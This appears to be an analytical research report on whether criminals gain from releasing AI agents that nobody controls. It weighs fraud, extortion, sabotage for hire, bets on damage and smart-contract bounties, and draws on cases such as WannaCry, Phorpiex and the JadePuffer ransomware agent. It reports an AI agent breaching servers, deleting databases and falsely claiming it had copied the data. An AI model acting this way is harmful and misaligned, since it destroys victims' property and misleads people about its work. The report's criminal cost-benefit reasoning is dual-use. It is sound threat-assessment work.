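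Money might come back to the launcher without control, at least for a while. A launcher who held 1% of a token worth $300 million would have $3 million on paper, and an ownerless agent could keep attracting buyers as well as a supervised one. But the launcher can collect the $3 million only if enough people are still buying when they sell, and a large sale pushes the price down. A launcher with control could keep the agent posting until the sale was over. Giving up control also doesn't fully reassure buyers, because it protects the tokens in the agent's wallet but still lets the launcher sell their own.

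Token income is also precarious. Qu and colleagues note that most agents of this kind depend on a single source, typically a memecoin, so one change in a platform's rules can leave them unable to keep running. Even Spore.fun, an experiment about self-sovereign agents, had an automatic off-switch. Its server stopped running an agent if the market value of the agent's token fell for two weeks.

### Whether agents can earn their keep

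A tax brings in nothing unless the agent earns more than it spends. The best evidence on what agents can earn honestly comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which used 240 projects that professionals had already completed. Most came from a freelance platform, and their median price was $200 and their average about $630. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept an agent's work as at least equal to the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Those projects were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or just over 1%, so its successes were mostly on cheaper work.

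Scores have risen quickly since then. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report from July, put Claude Fable 5 at 16.1%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, more than sixteen times the best score thirteen months earlier.

A successful project can still lose money, and failed ones always do. In the July tests, Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project, while other models could spend up to $50. If an agent spent the full $150 every time and its successes were spread evenly over cheap and expensive projects, it would break even at a success rate of about 24%. Fable 5 would have fallen short at 16.1%, and Fable 5.2 would comfortably exceed that rate on the same budget. If the agent's successes leaned towards cheap projects as much as those of Manus did, it would need a rate of about 50%, and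 even Fable 5.2 would lose money. With an even spread and $50 spent per project, the break-even rate is about 8%, which Claude Opus 4.8 just passed with 8.3% and GPT-5.5 missed with 6.3%. These estimates are rough because agents may have spent less than the cap.

Qu and colleagues complained in April that researchers had no comprehensive test measuring revenue and cost together. The Remote Labor Index measures some of this. Its "dollars earned" figure counts revenue but not costs. Another measure, "autoflation", shows how much cheaper the whole set of projects becomes when a client uses an agent wherever it succeeds for less than a human would charge. But autoflation leaves out what the agent spent on projects it failed, which an agent funded by its own earnings would have to cover.

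Cost figures from elsewhere don't settle the matter. In *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, O'Shei (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cost an average of $26.54 per task on a general intelligence benchmark. That is much less than a $200 commission, but the median project in the Remote Labor Index took a professional 11.5 hours and would probably cost an agent more than a benchmark question does. The index also leaves out work that involves talking to clients, whom a freelancing agent would have to find and satisfy. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group sets for its employees.

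An agent that must survive without anyone's permission would have to run on an open-weight model instead of Fable 5.2. If open-weight models trail the frontier by 3 to 12 months in freelance work too, the best open-weight agents in November 2026 were about as good as the leading agents at some point between November 2025 and August 2026. The top score on the index rose from about 2.5% to at least 16% over roughly that period. Whether such an agent could support itself depends heavily on its costs. If each project cost it $20, a success rate of just over 3% would be enough.

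An agent could also be selective about the jobs it takes. Qu and colleagues point out that it doesn't have to be profitable at everything, or all the time, to keep itself going. Even in 2025, agents sometimes matched professionals at audio editing, logo design and report writing, and an agent that took only such jobs could break even sooner than the averages suggest. But thousands of other agents could take the same jobs, and Qu and colleagues expect such competition to push prices down.

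## Which crimes could work without a controller

An AI agent that struggles to cover its costs with honest freelance work might earn more from crime, since a fraudster doesn't need satisfied customers. Whether the person who launched the agent gets any of the money depends on the crime. Fraud and extortion take money from victims after the launch, so the money has to reach the launcher while nobody controls the agent. If the agent instead commits sabotage for the launcher's client, or harms a company whose shares the launcher has bet against, the launcher gets the money from the client or the trade, and the agent never handles it.

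In each case, an agent the criminal can recall would save just as much labour, so releasing one that nobody controls would need some other advantage to be worthwhile.

### Fraud left to run

The agent that collects deposits on holiday flats that don't exist could have the deposits sent to a fixed address belonging to the launcher. Victims would pay one at a time, starting soon after the launch. Payments would continue only while the adverts reached people who believed them and the address still accepted money.

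All of this stops working over time, as platforms remove the advertiser and freeze the accounts that receive deposits. The story and wording that the fraudster reuses on each victim also become known. Hughes and colleagues explain that high-volume cybercrime relies on reused material, so defenders can search for recurring phrases and website templates and block them. AI weakens this defence because a model can word every message differently and behave more like a person. An agent that rewrites its own adverts should therefore last longer than older spam software did. But new wording doesn't hide a payment address that dozens of victims have already reported.

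Competition also reduces the takings. If a fraud is easy enough for an unattended agent to run, other people's agents can run it too. Hughes and colleagues adopt a model in which a criminal business grows until it reaches "saturation", where rivals competing for the same resources set a hard limit.

As an invented example, suppose a fraud takes in 1,000 on its first day and takings fall by 10% each day. If the launcher abandons the agent, the fraud brings in 10,000 in total, about 5,200 of it in the first week. A launcher who keeps control can replace closed accounts and change the story. If doing this once a week brings takings back up to 1,000 a day, the launcher collects about 5,200 every week and by the end of the second week has earned more than the abandoned fraud ever would.

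A detached agent still earns its launcher far more than an ownerless one, because most of the money comes in early, when the payout address is most likely to work. Later, a platform may close the address or a rival may take over the agent. If the address in this example failed after two weeks, the launcher would already have received 77% of everything the fraud could make. An ownerless agent would send the launcher nothing. It could spend its takings on its own survival, but the fraud would bring in less and less. A fraudster who wanted to walk away would therefore have strong reason to set up a payout address first.

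A launcher can also make up for lost control by launching another agent. They can give the new agent a different address and story instead of repairing the old fraud, and leave the old agent to collect what it can. For short frauds, this may cost no more than repair, though having the key to each agent might still be useful if one began to attract attention.

Account closures matter less when the fraud is a smart contract. Marino and Juels imagine an agent whose operator tells it to increase its cryptocurrency holdings in any way it likes. The agent sets up a blockchain contract that runs a pyramid scheme, paying earlier investors with later investors' money. The agent can keep drawing proceeds while it is running, and if it stops, the contract may go on attracting victims. No platform can close the scheme the way it would close an account. But Marino and Juels acknowledge that some contracts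 contain "escape hatches" that let somebody intervene, and that the Ethereum blockchain has reversed its records at least once.

A pyramid scheme's takings fall even if its contract is permanent, because the scheme runs out of recruits and warnings about it spread. But if the contract assigns the launcher a share, the launcher receives it whether or not the agent still exists.

### Extortion by an agent nobody can call off

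Unlike a victim of fraud, a victim of extortion knows what is happening and has to decide whether paying will help. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, a study of military threats, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguishes taking what you want by force from making someone hand it over. The second works only if the victim expects harm and can avoid it by complying. Schelling writes that certain death may stun a victim but leaves them no choice.

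In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling also makes a distinction that matters for uncontrolled agents. Some threats aim to stop a person from acting, as a minefield does, while others aim to make a person act, as a ransom demand does. A minefield can be fully automatic because it does no harm as long as the other side stays away. To make a person act, the threatener usually has to start the harm and continue it until the person gives in. It must be possible to stop or reverse the harm, because otherwise the victim gains nothing by giving in.

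Schelling uses a scene from the film of *A High Wind in Jamaica* to show how hard it can be to make a threat believable. A pirate captain holds a knife to a captive's throat to find out where some money is, and his mate laughs because a dead man can't tell them and the captive knows it. An agent that nobody can call off would remove this doubt, since it would carry out the threat even if its launcher would lose the ransom. The victim also couldn't frighten the agent into backing down. Schelling remarks that a driver who threatens a collision can't force an unmanned vehicle off the road.

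However, the victim is buying an end to the attack, and an agent that nobody can call off can't provide one. We can put the two sides together in a simple formula:

most a victim would pay = harm × (chance of harm after refusing − chance of harm after paying)

The table applies it to an attack that would do 100,000 worth of harm, with invented chances.

| Attacker | Chance of harm after refusing | Chance of harm after paying | Most the victim would pay |
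|---|---|---|---|
| Gang with live control | 80% | 10% | 70,000 |
| Agent that nobody can stop | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Agent with a coded stop rule | 100% | 15% | 85,000 |

Giving up control makes it certain that the agent will carry out its threat, which raises what the victim would pay by 20,000. It also makes the harm certain even after payment, which lowers that amount by 90,000, so even a terrified victim may pay nothing.

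An early description of such an attack comes from a podcast interview, *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024). Zittrain, a professor at Harvard Law School, warned of "set-it-and-forget-it" agents that keep running long after the people who started them are gone. A person could pay for ten years of computing in advance, or give an agent enough money to run for a long time. In one example, which he compared to a curse, someone pays $500 to make another person miserable online. The agent follows the target from site to site, posing as a crowd of critics, even after the person who launched it has forgotten the grudge.

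Part of this has since come close to happening. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a Shamblog post by the agent's target, describes personalised harassment as cheap to produce and hard to trace. The agent's operator, who later came forward, had given it a fairly tame description of its character in plain English, with no instruction to be malicious. The case shows that an agent can do this kind of harm with little direction, but not that anybody can make money from it. Zittrain's curse doesn't show that either, since it costs $500 to launch and there is nobody a victim could pay to stop it.

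A rule written into the agent before launch could restore the promise by ending the attack when a set sum reaches a set address by a set date. The blockchain's ledger is public, so anyone can see the payment, and nobody has to answer messages or decide whether to keep their word. The launcher couldn't continue the attack out of greed. In the table's last row, the rule works 85% of the time, and the victim would pay more than they would pay the gang, because both the threat and the promise are believable.

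The last row depends on that 85%, and a fixed rule is bad at several things extortionists have to do, including bargaining and setting deadlines. Ransomware victims paid more often when a gang opened high and then offered a discount, which a rule with a single price can't do. The launcher could write a series of discounts into the rule, but a victim who knew about them would wait for the lowest price. Schelling points out that a deadline must give the victim enough time to comply, but not so much that the victim doesn't need to. A company may need weeks to consult its insurer and buy cryptocurrency, and a gang can grant an extension when it sees that the company is trying to pay.

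An AI agent could do the bargaining, but an agent free to lower its price is also free to raise it or demand a second payment. The more judgement the launcher leaves to the agent, the less the rule guarantees, and the victim again has to trust an extortionist.

The victim also has to believe that the rule governs the agent, which is hard to prove. Sealed hardware of the kind Hu and colleagues describe could show which code one copy is running, but not that every other copy will obey the same rule. If the threat is to publish stolen data, an agent bound by a rule can't prove it has deleted the data any better than a gang can. A newly launched agent also has no record of keeping its word, and Schelling notes that without a long record, a promise not to come back for more is hard to demonstrate in advance. He adds that ordinary blackmailers have the same trouble.

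Errors may be the most expensive problem. A payment can arrive slightly short after fees, or one copy of the agent can be offline when the others stop. A gang can check a receipt and correct the error, as one did for the manufacturer with the missing keys, but the victim of a detached agent has nobody to contact. In the example above, each ten-percentage-point increase in the rate of failure after payment lowers the sum a victim would pay by 10,000. If the rule failed 30% of the time instead of 15%, the agent would be worth no more to its launcher than the gang is.

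The launcher can also put a stop rule on an agent they can recall. The agent still stops automatically, and the launcher can step in if the rule fails. The threat becomes somewhat less credible, because a victim who suspects that a person could relent may hold out, but in the example that costs the launcher at most 20,000. Giving up control would therefore pay only if the rule almost never fails and the price needs no bargaining. Low, fixed demands come closest to meeting these conditions, but ransomware victims have tended to ignore such demands.

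Criminals also don't have to give up control of their agents to attack many victims. Eurojust's *Teenagers suspected of leading ransomware group arrested during international operation* describes the closure of KillSec, a group that stole data and threatened to publish it. Investigators linked the group to almost 1,000 attacks and identified a 16-year-old as its main operator. If a teenager can control an operation that size, the number of victims is a weak reason to give up control, although the arrests show that keeping control carries a risk of being caught.

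An agent that nobody can call off may be better suited to deterrence, like Schelling's minefield. A criminal might warn that an arrest would trigger the release of damaging files. The criminal doesn't have to promise to stop anything, because nothing has started, and the threat is more believable if the criminal can't cancel it. But it protects money the criminal already has and doesn't bring in more.

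### Sabotage for hire

When a client pays a criminal to cause damage to somebody else, the criminal can profit even if the agent has no way to send money back. This removes the main obstacle to releasing an agent that nobody controls.

Suppose a client pays 60,000 in advance, and the costs and risks are the invented ones from the earlier profit model, including a loss of 400,000 if the police catch the launcher.

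| Agent | Fee | Costs | Chance of capture × loss | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | 60,000 | 10,000 | 0.05 × 400,000 = 20,000 | 30,000 |
| Released | 60,000 | 2,000 | 0.03 × 400,000 = 12,000 | 46,000 |

Release earns 16,000 more than keeping control. Half of that comes from lower costs and half from the assumption that a launcher who gives up control is less likely to get caught. If the chance of capture after release were 7%, the two would earn the same, and above that release would earn less. An uncontrolled attack that spread to hospitals and set off a large police investigation could easily push the chance that high.

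Releasing the agent has a smaller advantage over keeping it recallable. A launcher who keeps the key but leaves the agent to work alone also spends only 2,000, so with a 5% chance of capture they gain 38,000. Release gains them 8,000 more, but only because it carries a lower chance of capture. The fee has already been paid in either case, so the advantage disappears if the chance of capture after release reaches 5%.

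But a seller who is paid in advance can keep the 60,000 and launch nothing, which is cheaper and less risky than any attack. The client can't go to court. A sensible client will therefore hold back some of the money or choose a seller with a reputation to protect, and either precaution makes control more valuable.

Suppose the client pays 30,000 at the start and 30,000 on proof of the damage. If a controlled agent always finished the job, a released one would have to finish it at least 47% of the time to earn the seller as much. The client might also want a discount for the extra uncertainty. If the seller could charge only 44,000 for a released agent, even if the client paid it all in advance, releasing the agent would no longer earn more than doing the job with a controlled one for 60,000.

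Clients want the damage limited to the target they chose. A client attacking a rival business, for example, doesn't want the attack to reach a supplier that both companies use. Clients also want the attack to stop at some point, because a larger attack brings a larger investigation, and they want evidence that the seller caused the damage and isn't taking credit for an accident. A seller without live control can't correct a wrong target or report back, and has to rely on the original instructions to cover everything.

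The sabotage that people can already buy online is mostly simpler than this. In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, many computers flood a website with traffic until ordinary visitors can't reach it. "Booter" services sell these attacks to anyone who pays. Greig (2026), in *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*, reports that in September 2026 American authorities seized one of the best-known services. Cybersecurity experts said it had more than 550,000 users and charged between €25 and €19,999 for an attack. It advertised itself as the longest-running and most respected platform of its kind.

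That advertisement makes sense only for a seller who expects customers to compare services and come back. The authorities seized a domain connected to NightmareStresser in 2022, but the service was still trading four years later, so its operators evidently thought the business worth rebuilding. A seller like this earns far more from the next thousand customers than from cutting corners on one job. Even with the larger sums in the example, a second commission makes keeping control more profitable, because two controlled jobs bring in 60,000 and a single released one brings in 46,000.

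Booters also show that criminals can automate attacks without giving up control of the system. The customer picks the target and pays, and software does the rest. The customer can check the result by trying to open the website, and the attack ends when the service stops sending traffic. Individual attacks need almost no supervision, but the operators still control the platform that launches them.

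But repeat trade leaves records that police can seize. In April 2026, an international police campaign called Operation PowerOFF targeted the customers as well as the sellers of DDoS-for-hire services. *Operation PowerOFF* (Paganini, 2026) reports that police shut down 53 domains, arrested four people and identified services with more than 75,000 users. According to *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (The Brussels Times, 2026), seized databases gave Europol, the European Union's police agency, information on more than three million user accounts. The campaign also placed warning messages on the blockchains that customers use to pay. A client with a lot to lose might reasonably avoid a service that keeps user accounts and look for a stranger who will do one job and disappear.

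A stranger of that kind is the most likely person to release an agent, and also the hardest for researchers to observe. Police find booters partly because booters advertise, so researchers can learn a good deal from police records about sellers of cheap, standard attacks, but very little about someone who accepts one large fee in private.

Sellers of physical violence also seem to keep control. The Brussels Times' *Europol arrests expose 'violence-as-a-service' networks in Spain, France, Morocco* (2026) covers five arrests by a task force that pursues people suspected of ordering attacks, finding others to carry them out and directing the crimes from abroad. One man, arrested in Paris, allegedly recruited people for such work. These organisers already distanced themselves from the attacks by hiring people in other countries, but the police still suspect them of directing the crimes. The comparison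 with AI agents is loose because a recruit can lose his nerve or talk to the police, which gives an organiser reasons to supervise that may not apply to software.

A built-in limit on how long an agent runs could satisfy some clients even if nobody controlled the agent. Zittrain and colleagues discuss a safeguard modelled on the internet's "time to live", the maximum number of hops a packet of data can make between machines before the network discards it to stop it circulating for ever. Zittrain suggests that agents should likewise stop after a certain number of steps until a person restarts them. He means this as protection for the public, but a saboteur could use the same idea to reassure a client that the attack would end. The limit wouldn't help if the agent had spent the whole time attacking the wrong company.

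Releasing an agent nobody controls therefore suits a seller who has already been paid, expects no more business from the client, and has a client who doesn't much mind how far the damage spreads. Such a seller could profit from the client's payment even though the agent earns no money.

### Bets on damage

A launcher can also profit without a client by trading in a financial market. A put option is the right to sell a share at a fixed price for a limited time. It becomes more valuable when the share price falls, so someone who buys put options on a company's shares and then harms the company may profit. The money comes from whoever took the other side of the trade, so the victim doesn't have to pay a ransom or trust the attacker.

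In 2017, a man named Sergej W. bombed the team bus of the German football club Borussia Dortmund to bring down the club's share price. The explosives, which he had put in a hedge outside a hotel, went off on 11 April as the bus left for a match, and injured the player Marc Bartra and a police officer. DW's *BVB bus attacker handed 14-year sentence* (2018) reports that a court in Dortmund found him guilty of 28 counts of attempted murder. He admitted building the bombs and setting them off to lower the share price, but said he hadn't meant to hurt anyone.

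Reports of what he stood to gain differ widely. The Irish Times' *Borussia Dortmund bus was bombed to cash in on shares*, written before the trial, gives the prosecutors' early figure of up to €4 million and mentions a consumer loan of €78,000. George Herald's *German sentenced to 14 years for Dortmund football team bus bomb* (2018) reports that prosecutors put the options at about €26,000 and his hoped-for gain at half a million euros. The later figures are probably more accurate.

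His trades gave him away. He had left letters at the scene suggesting an Islamist attack, and The Irish Times reports that the police briefly followed that lead until his bank contacted them. He had taken out the loan six days before the attack, and hours before the explosions someone using the team hotel's internet connection had bought 15,000 options on the club's shares. He also drew attention at the hotel by insisting on a room facing the road and ordering a steak in the restaurant after the blasts. The police arrested him ten days after the attack. DW's *Borussia Dortmund suspect may have planned more attacks* (2017) reports that his internet history showed he had looked into several other companies beforehand.

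If an AI agent had done the damage, he wouldn't have needed the hotel room, but he would still have needed the options. Investigators looking for who profited can find a large, well-timed bet even if they know nothing about the weapon. Releasing the agent removes the launcher's connection to the attack, but investigators can still trace him through the money.

In the later figures, the bettor stakes 26,000 for a possible gain of 500,000, and breaks even if the attack succeeds about 5% of the time, as long as nobody gets caught. If the trades give the police a 50% chance of catching the bettor, and capture again costs 400,000, the attack has to succeed about 43% of the time to break even. One case is limited evidence, since anyone who has done this successfully won't appear in court reports. But the weakness it exposed comes from how the scheme makes money, so a better weapon doesn't remove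 it.

Timing is another reason to keep control. The damage has to become public and worry investors before the options expire. Investigators believe that Sergej W. watched the bus pull out and set off the bombs by remote control a minute later. An agent that chose its own moment might strike after the options had expired, or do damage that the company could keep quiet. But once the harm is done and the price has fallen, the bettor needs nothing more from the agent, so a launcher could keep control until it strikes and then abandon it.

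Smart contracts could separate the bettor from the attack even further. In 2016, Juels, Kosba and Shi examined how criminals might use smart contracts, and Marino and Juels draw on that work in discussing AI agents. The central idea is an automatic bounty. Someone puts money in a contract, which pays whoever brings about a particular event if it can establish that the event has happened. This lets criminals who don't trust one another do business. Juels, Kosba and Shi feared this could "enable new underground ecosystems".

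Marino and Juels extend their pyramid-scheme story with a hypothetical in which the agent uses a prediction market, where people trade on whether future events will happen, to bet its takings on the deaths of politicians. To help win the bet, it offers a bounty for killing them. Whoever claims the bounty might never learn that an AI agent offered it, and the offer could remain open long after somebody shut the agent down. The winnings go to the agent, so a human who launched it would have to hold the bet personally to profit.

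A bounty of this kind needs no controller, and it prevents a saboteur from taking the fee and doing nothing. But the contract depends on an oracle, a service that supplies it with information about outside events. If the oracle reports something false, the contract pays the wrong person and nobody can get the money back. The person who posted the bounty may also be unable to withdraw it after closing the bet or deciding that the police are too close. And they have to fund the bounty beforehand, so the bet must win more than the bounty costs. That requires a bigger position, which is easier to notice.

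A bet placed in cryptocurrency might hide the bettor's name better than an order through a bank did in Dortmund. But the bettor still needs enough people in the market to take the other side, and few will once they suspect that someone is arranging the outcome.

### How the schemes compare

The table ranks the schemes by how much a profit-seeking criminal could gain from giving up control of the agents, with the largest gain first.

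| Scheme | Who pays, and when | What must work after launch | Can an ownerless agent pay off? | When release beats a recallable agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sabotage for hire | A client, before the attack if the seller can arrange it | The agent finds the right target | Yes | When it lowers the chance of capture and the seller expects no repeat business |
| 2. Bets on damage | Other traders, after the damage | The damage comes before the bet expires | Yes | Seldom, because timing matters and the trades can still expose the bettor |
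| 3. Fraud left to run | Victims, mostly in the first weeks | The script and the payout address | No | Only when keeping the key costs more than repairs would earn |
| 4. Extortion | Victims, once the attack has begun | The attack stops on payment, and somebody can fix mistakes | No | Only with a fixed price and a stop rule that almost never fails |

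## Does the money arrive when nobody is steering?

The sums behind that ranking are invented, but criminals have released real programs that they could not fully control. Many of these programs collected cryptocurrency, and researchers have used the public ledger to count some of the payments. Somebody always meant to collect the money, so the programs are closer to detached agents than to ownerless ones. They show how well a payout channel works when its owner can do little to help.

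### What worms were for

Halstead and Righetti examined why people launched 17 major worms between 1999 and 2017. They judge that about a quarter were clearly meant to make money and another 12% may have been. Others were acts of destruction or displays of skill. Nobody knows the motive for about 30%, but Halstead and Righetti doubt it was money, because those worms had no obvious way to make any.

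The clear and possible cases come to six worms.

| Worm | Year | Computers infected | Financial aim | How it could make money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mimail | 2003 | About 21,000 | Clear | Some variants stole credit card details, and spammers may have paid for its attacks on anti-spam groups |
| SoBig | 2003 | Over 1 million | Possible | Sending spam |
| MyDoom | 2004 | About 500,000 | Possible | Attacks on chosen companies' websites |
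| Storm | 2007 | 1 to 50 million | Clear | Selling attacks on websites |
| Conficker | 2008 | About 10 million | Clear | A network of machines for later use |
| WannaCry | 2017 | About 230,000 | Clear | Ransoms |

Of these worms, only WannaCry demanded money from its victims. Storm belonged to the Russian Business Network, a crime group that charged a fee to flood the websites of anti-spam groups and security companies with traffic. Somebody had to tell the infected machines which sites to attack. Conficker also gave its makers a network they could command, though it became too conspicuous to use. For both groups, infecting millions of computers was only preparation for earning money.

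The list probably leaves out the worms that would best support the opposite view, those that quietly made money for their makers. It comes from a dataset by researcher Tom Johansmeyer, who included a worm only if a public source put the damage above $800 million, and a quietly profitable worm would rarely attract such an estimate. Halstead and Righetti also distrust many of those damage figures.

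### WannaCry

WannaCry began spreading around the world on 12 May 2017, apparently to raise money for North Korea. It encrypted the files on each computer it infected and demanded a ransom in Bitcoin. Halstead and Righetti estimate the economic damage at roughly $1 billion, and think it could have been as much as $4 billion. The addresses that collected the ransoms received only about $250,000, which is just over a dollar for each infected computer and about a dollar for every $4,000 of estimated damage.

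An FBI affidavit that the US Department of Justice released in 2018 gives a lower figure of over $140,000 from about 330 victims by early August 2017. The two estimates may reflect different prices for the same bitcoins. According to the affidavit, the attackers moved the money through cryptocurrency exchanges that month and converted it into Monero, a cryptocurrency that hides who pays whom. Halstead and Righetti consider it unclear whether North Korea ever cashed out any of it. But the payout channel worked, since the attackers could move whatever victims paid, and WannaCry earned so little because hardly anyone paid.

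WannaCry's victims had good reason not to pay. Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) explains that rival ransomware such as Cerber gave each victim a separate identity number and Bitcoin address, so the gang knew whose files to unlock. WannaCry's victims all paid into the same three addresses. SecurityWeek reports that, according to the security firm Symantec, WannaCry's makers had intended to give each victim a separate address, but a bug prevented it. McAfee's *Is WannaCry Really Ransomware?* says the program did assign every computer an identity number and sent it to the attackers when a victim pressed a "Check Payment" button, but nothing connected that number to a payment.

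Two days into the WannaCry outbreak, Check Point Research was telling victims not to pay, because it knew of nobody who had recovered any files. England's National Health Service (NHS) gave its organisations the same advice. WannaCry infected at least 37 of its trusts, which run services such as hospitals, but no NHS organisation paid.

A lack of control can't explain all of this, because the attackers had some. McAfee found that their servers were running and could send messages to victims. Soon after the release, victims who clicked "Check Payment" began to receive a request for their Bitcoin addresses, apparently so that the attackers could match payments by hand. According to the FBI affidavit, the victims who recovered their files did so only after contacting the attackers and proving that they had paid. This didn't work reliably. McAfee got no keys in its own limited tests, and Check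 Point Research got no reply to its messages.

WannaCry even had an off-switch. Before encrypting anything, it checked whether a certain web address was in use and stopped if it was. Seven hours into the attack, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins registered the address for a small fee and halted most of the damage. The attackers could presumably have done the same at any time.

Bad code therefore explains much of the shortfall, and the attackers may have written some of it in haste. They probably copied part of the WannaCry worm from software that a security company had published only three days before the outbreak. Earlier versions of WannaCry, from February to April 2017, could spread only inside networks whose passwords the attackers had already stolen, and they hit few victims. The attackers could have matched those few payments to victims by hand, but the same payment system may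 have become unworkable once they attached it to a worm.

Some researchers suspect that WannaCry's release was an accident. Hutchins has suggested, based on the flaws in its code, that it escaped early. In IBTimes UK's *'Targeted attack gone wrong'*, John Wetzel of the security company Recorded Future argues that criminals planning a large attack would have set up a payment address for each victim, so the use of only a handful suggests an accident. The bug Symantec found weakens that argument, because it explains the shared addresses even if the release was deliberate. Hutchins could still be right, in which case WannaCry doesn't show what criminals choose to release, but it still shows how little a faulty program can earn once it is loose.

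North Korea has taken far more money by choosing its targets than it did with WannaCry. Halstead and Righetti cite the $81 million it stole from Bangladesh's central bank, more than 300 times WannaCry's takings, and a later theft of up to $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange. It is unclear how much of the stolen money North Korea will be able to keep.

Better code would have closed only part of this gap. The FBI's figures imply an average payment of about $424. If WannaCry had worked properly and victims had paid that amount for 2% of the infected computers, the total would have been just under $2 million. Matching the bank theft would have taken payments for about 191,000 computers, or 83% of those infected. The ransom was also far below what some victims could have paid. Dark Reading's *WannaCry* notes that one hospital, Hollywood Presbyterian, paid 40 bitcoins in a 2016 ransomware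 attack. When that article appeared, WannaCry had collected roughly 44 bitcoins, or about $80,000, from victims all over the world.

A person in control could have picked out the hospitals and charged them more, but an AI agent might do that without a controller. So WannaCry is weaker evidence for the value of control than the comparison with the bank theft suggests. It shows that a fixed program earns very little when the ransom is low and paying doesn't reliably restore the victim's files. It doesn't show whether an agent with better judgement could make money without the control of whoever launched it.

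### An agent that lost the key

JadePuffer, the ransomware attack that an AI agent carried out from end to end, is a first test of that judgement. Clark (2026), who directs threat research at Sysdig, describes in *JADEPUFFER* what the company saw the agent do. The agent broke into one server, used that server to reach the victim's main database server, and ran more than 600 separate pieces of code along the way. When a login failed, it worked out why and issued a correct fix within 31 seconds.

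The agent was much worse at the part that earns money. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. It generated a random encryption key, displayed it once and, by Sysdig's account, never stored or sent it anywhere. Even a victim who paid in full could not have recovered the records. Somebody reading the agent's output at the right moment could have copied the key, but Clark treats it as lost.

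The agent then deleted whole databases. It wrote in a code comment that it had already copied the data to another server, but Clark found no evidence of this. The attackers may therefore have had no stolen data to sell back either.

The ransom note named a Bitcoin address that appears as an example throughout the documentation for Bitcoin developers. Clark gives two possible explanations and can't tell which is right. The agent may have reproduced the address from its training data, in which case any ransom would have gone to a stranger who collects money that people send there by mistake. Or the operator may control the address and have given it to the agent. The address has received about 46 bitcoins in 737 transactions, and its owner moves every deposit out immediately. But those deposits can't be counted as JadePuffer's earnings, because anyone who copied the example could have sent them.

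If the first reading is right, the agent had no working payout channel and nobody had noticed. Its launcher would have been in the same position as someone who launches an ownerless agent, but through carelessness rather than by choice.

JadePuffer did have an owner, though. The first server it broke into contacted the operator's machine every 30 minutes, so there was a command channel, and the ransom note gave a contact email address. The attack therefore shows what can happen when nobody supervises an agent, but not what happens when nobody owns it.

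The security company Expel thinks the coverage made too much of the agent (Scholes, 2026, *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*). Expel's Aaron Walton complains that many reports use the name JadePuffer for the software, when Sysdig gave it to the operator. He stresses that a person directed the model, and thinks that this person looked like an amateur, who hadn't made sure the agent kept the keys or provided a Bitcoin address for the ransom. His point about the address assumes Clark's first reading, but his point about the keys holds on either. A more careful person could have told the agent to save the keys, tested that it did, and then left it alone. So the failure may reflect one person's poor preparation more than any general need for control.

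### The operator comes back

A later attack is better evidence of the value of control. Later in July, an attack with the same contact address hit the server where the first one had begun. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER evolves*, reports that the agent tried this time to deploy ENCFORGE, a program built to encrypt about 180 types of file. Many of these hold trained AI models or the data behind them, and Clark estimates that rebuilding a single business AI model costs $75,000 to $500,000.

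ENCFORGE instead uses an RSA key pair, in which the public key locks data and only the private key can unlock it. The program carries the public key. It encrypts the victim's files with a fresh key, then locks that fresh key with the public one. Whoever holds the private key can unlock the fresh key later, even if the agent has stopped running and kept no record of what it did.

This should restore the operator's ability to sell recovery, if the operator holds the private key and has a working decryption tool. Clark's evidence is about the program's design, and doesn't show that any victim has paid or recovered files. ENCFORGE also can't send data out, so the operator can't use it to steal files and threaten to publish them. That leaves only recovery to sell, and a victim with good backups has little reason to pay for it.

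The new ransom note also changes how victims would pay. It gives no Bitcoin address. Victims have to email an identity number, and the note promises payment instructions and a key within 48 hours. It threatens to delete the key if a victim doesn't write within seven days. The agent handled neither the key nor the payment address in this attack. In the first attack it handled both, and it lost the key and may have invented the address.

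Clark sees the change as a sign that an operator is investing in reusable tools. An AI agent may have written much of the new program, but somebody came back with a better one, which a person who had walked away after launching the first attack could not have done.

ENCFORGE also shows that a launcher who holds the private key and answers the emails can sell recovery without being able to redirect or stop the agent. The harm is already done when the victim reads the note, so the launcher doesn't have to call anything off. This makes giving up control of the agent more practical than it would be in an attack that continues until somebody stops it. But the launcher still has to deal with every victim, so giving up that control saves no work on the sale.

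### Thefts that need no conversation

Some malware makes money without anyone having to bargain with victims, answer their emails or give them anything in return. Cryptocurrency addresses are too long to type comfortably, so people copy and paste them. "Clipping" malware replaces the copied address with the thief's, and a victim who doesn't notice sends the money to the thief.

*Phorpiex botnet is back with a new Twizt* (Bukhteyev, 2021) describes a botnet, a network of infected computers under one command, that has done this for years. Phorpiex's command servers shut down in July 2021 and showed no activity for about two months. The number of infected computers stayed almost constant, and they kept stealing because clipping doesn't need a server. Between November 2020 and November 2021, Phorpiex diverted 969 payments worth almost half a million dollars at the prices of the time. If the thefts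 were spread evenly over the year, about 160 of them, worth some $80,000, happened while the servers were down.

One of the thieves' Bitcoin addresses, which first appeared in 2018, had received 11 bitcoins in more than 500 transactions. The computers that used it were still active when Bukhteyev wrote, although their servers had gone offline. Some of the bitcoins probably arrived while the servers still worked.

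Phorpiex is the best evidence that criminals can profit without live control. For weeks nobody could send the network orders through its servers, but the thefts continued. Bukhteyev adds that even arresting the people behind it wouldn't protect those whose computers were already infected. The money would still go to the same addresses, although only someone with the keys could spend it.

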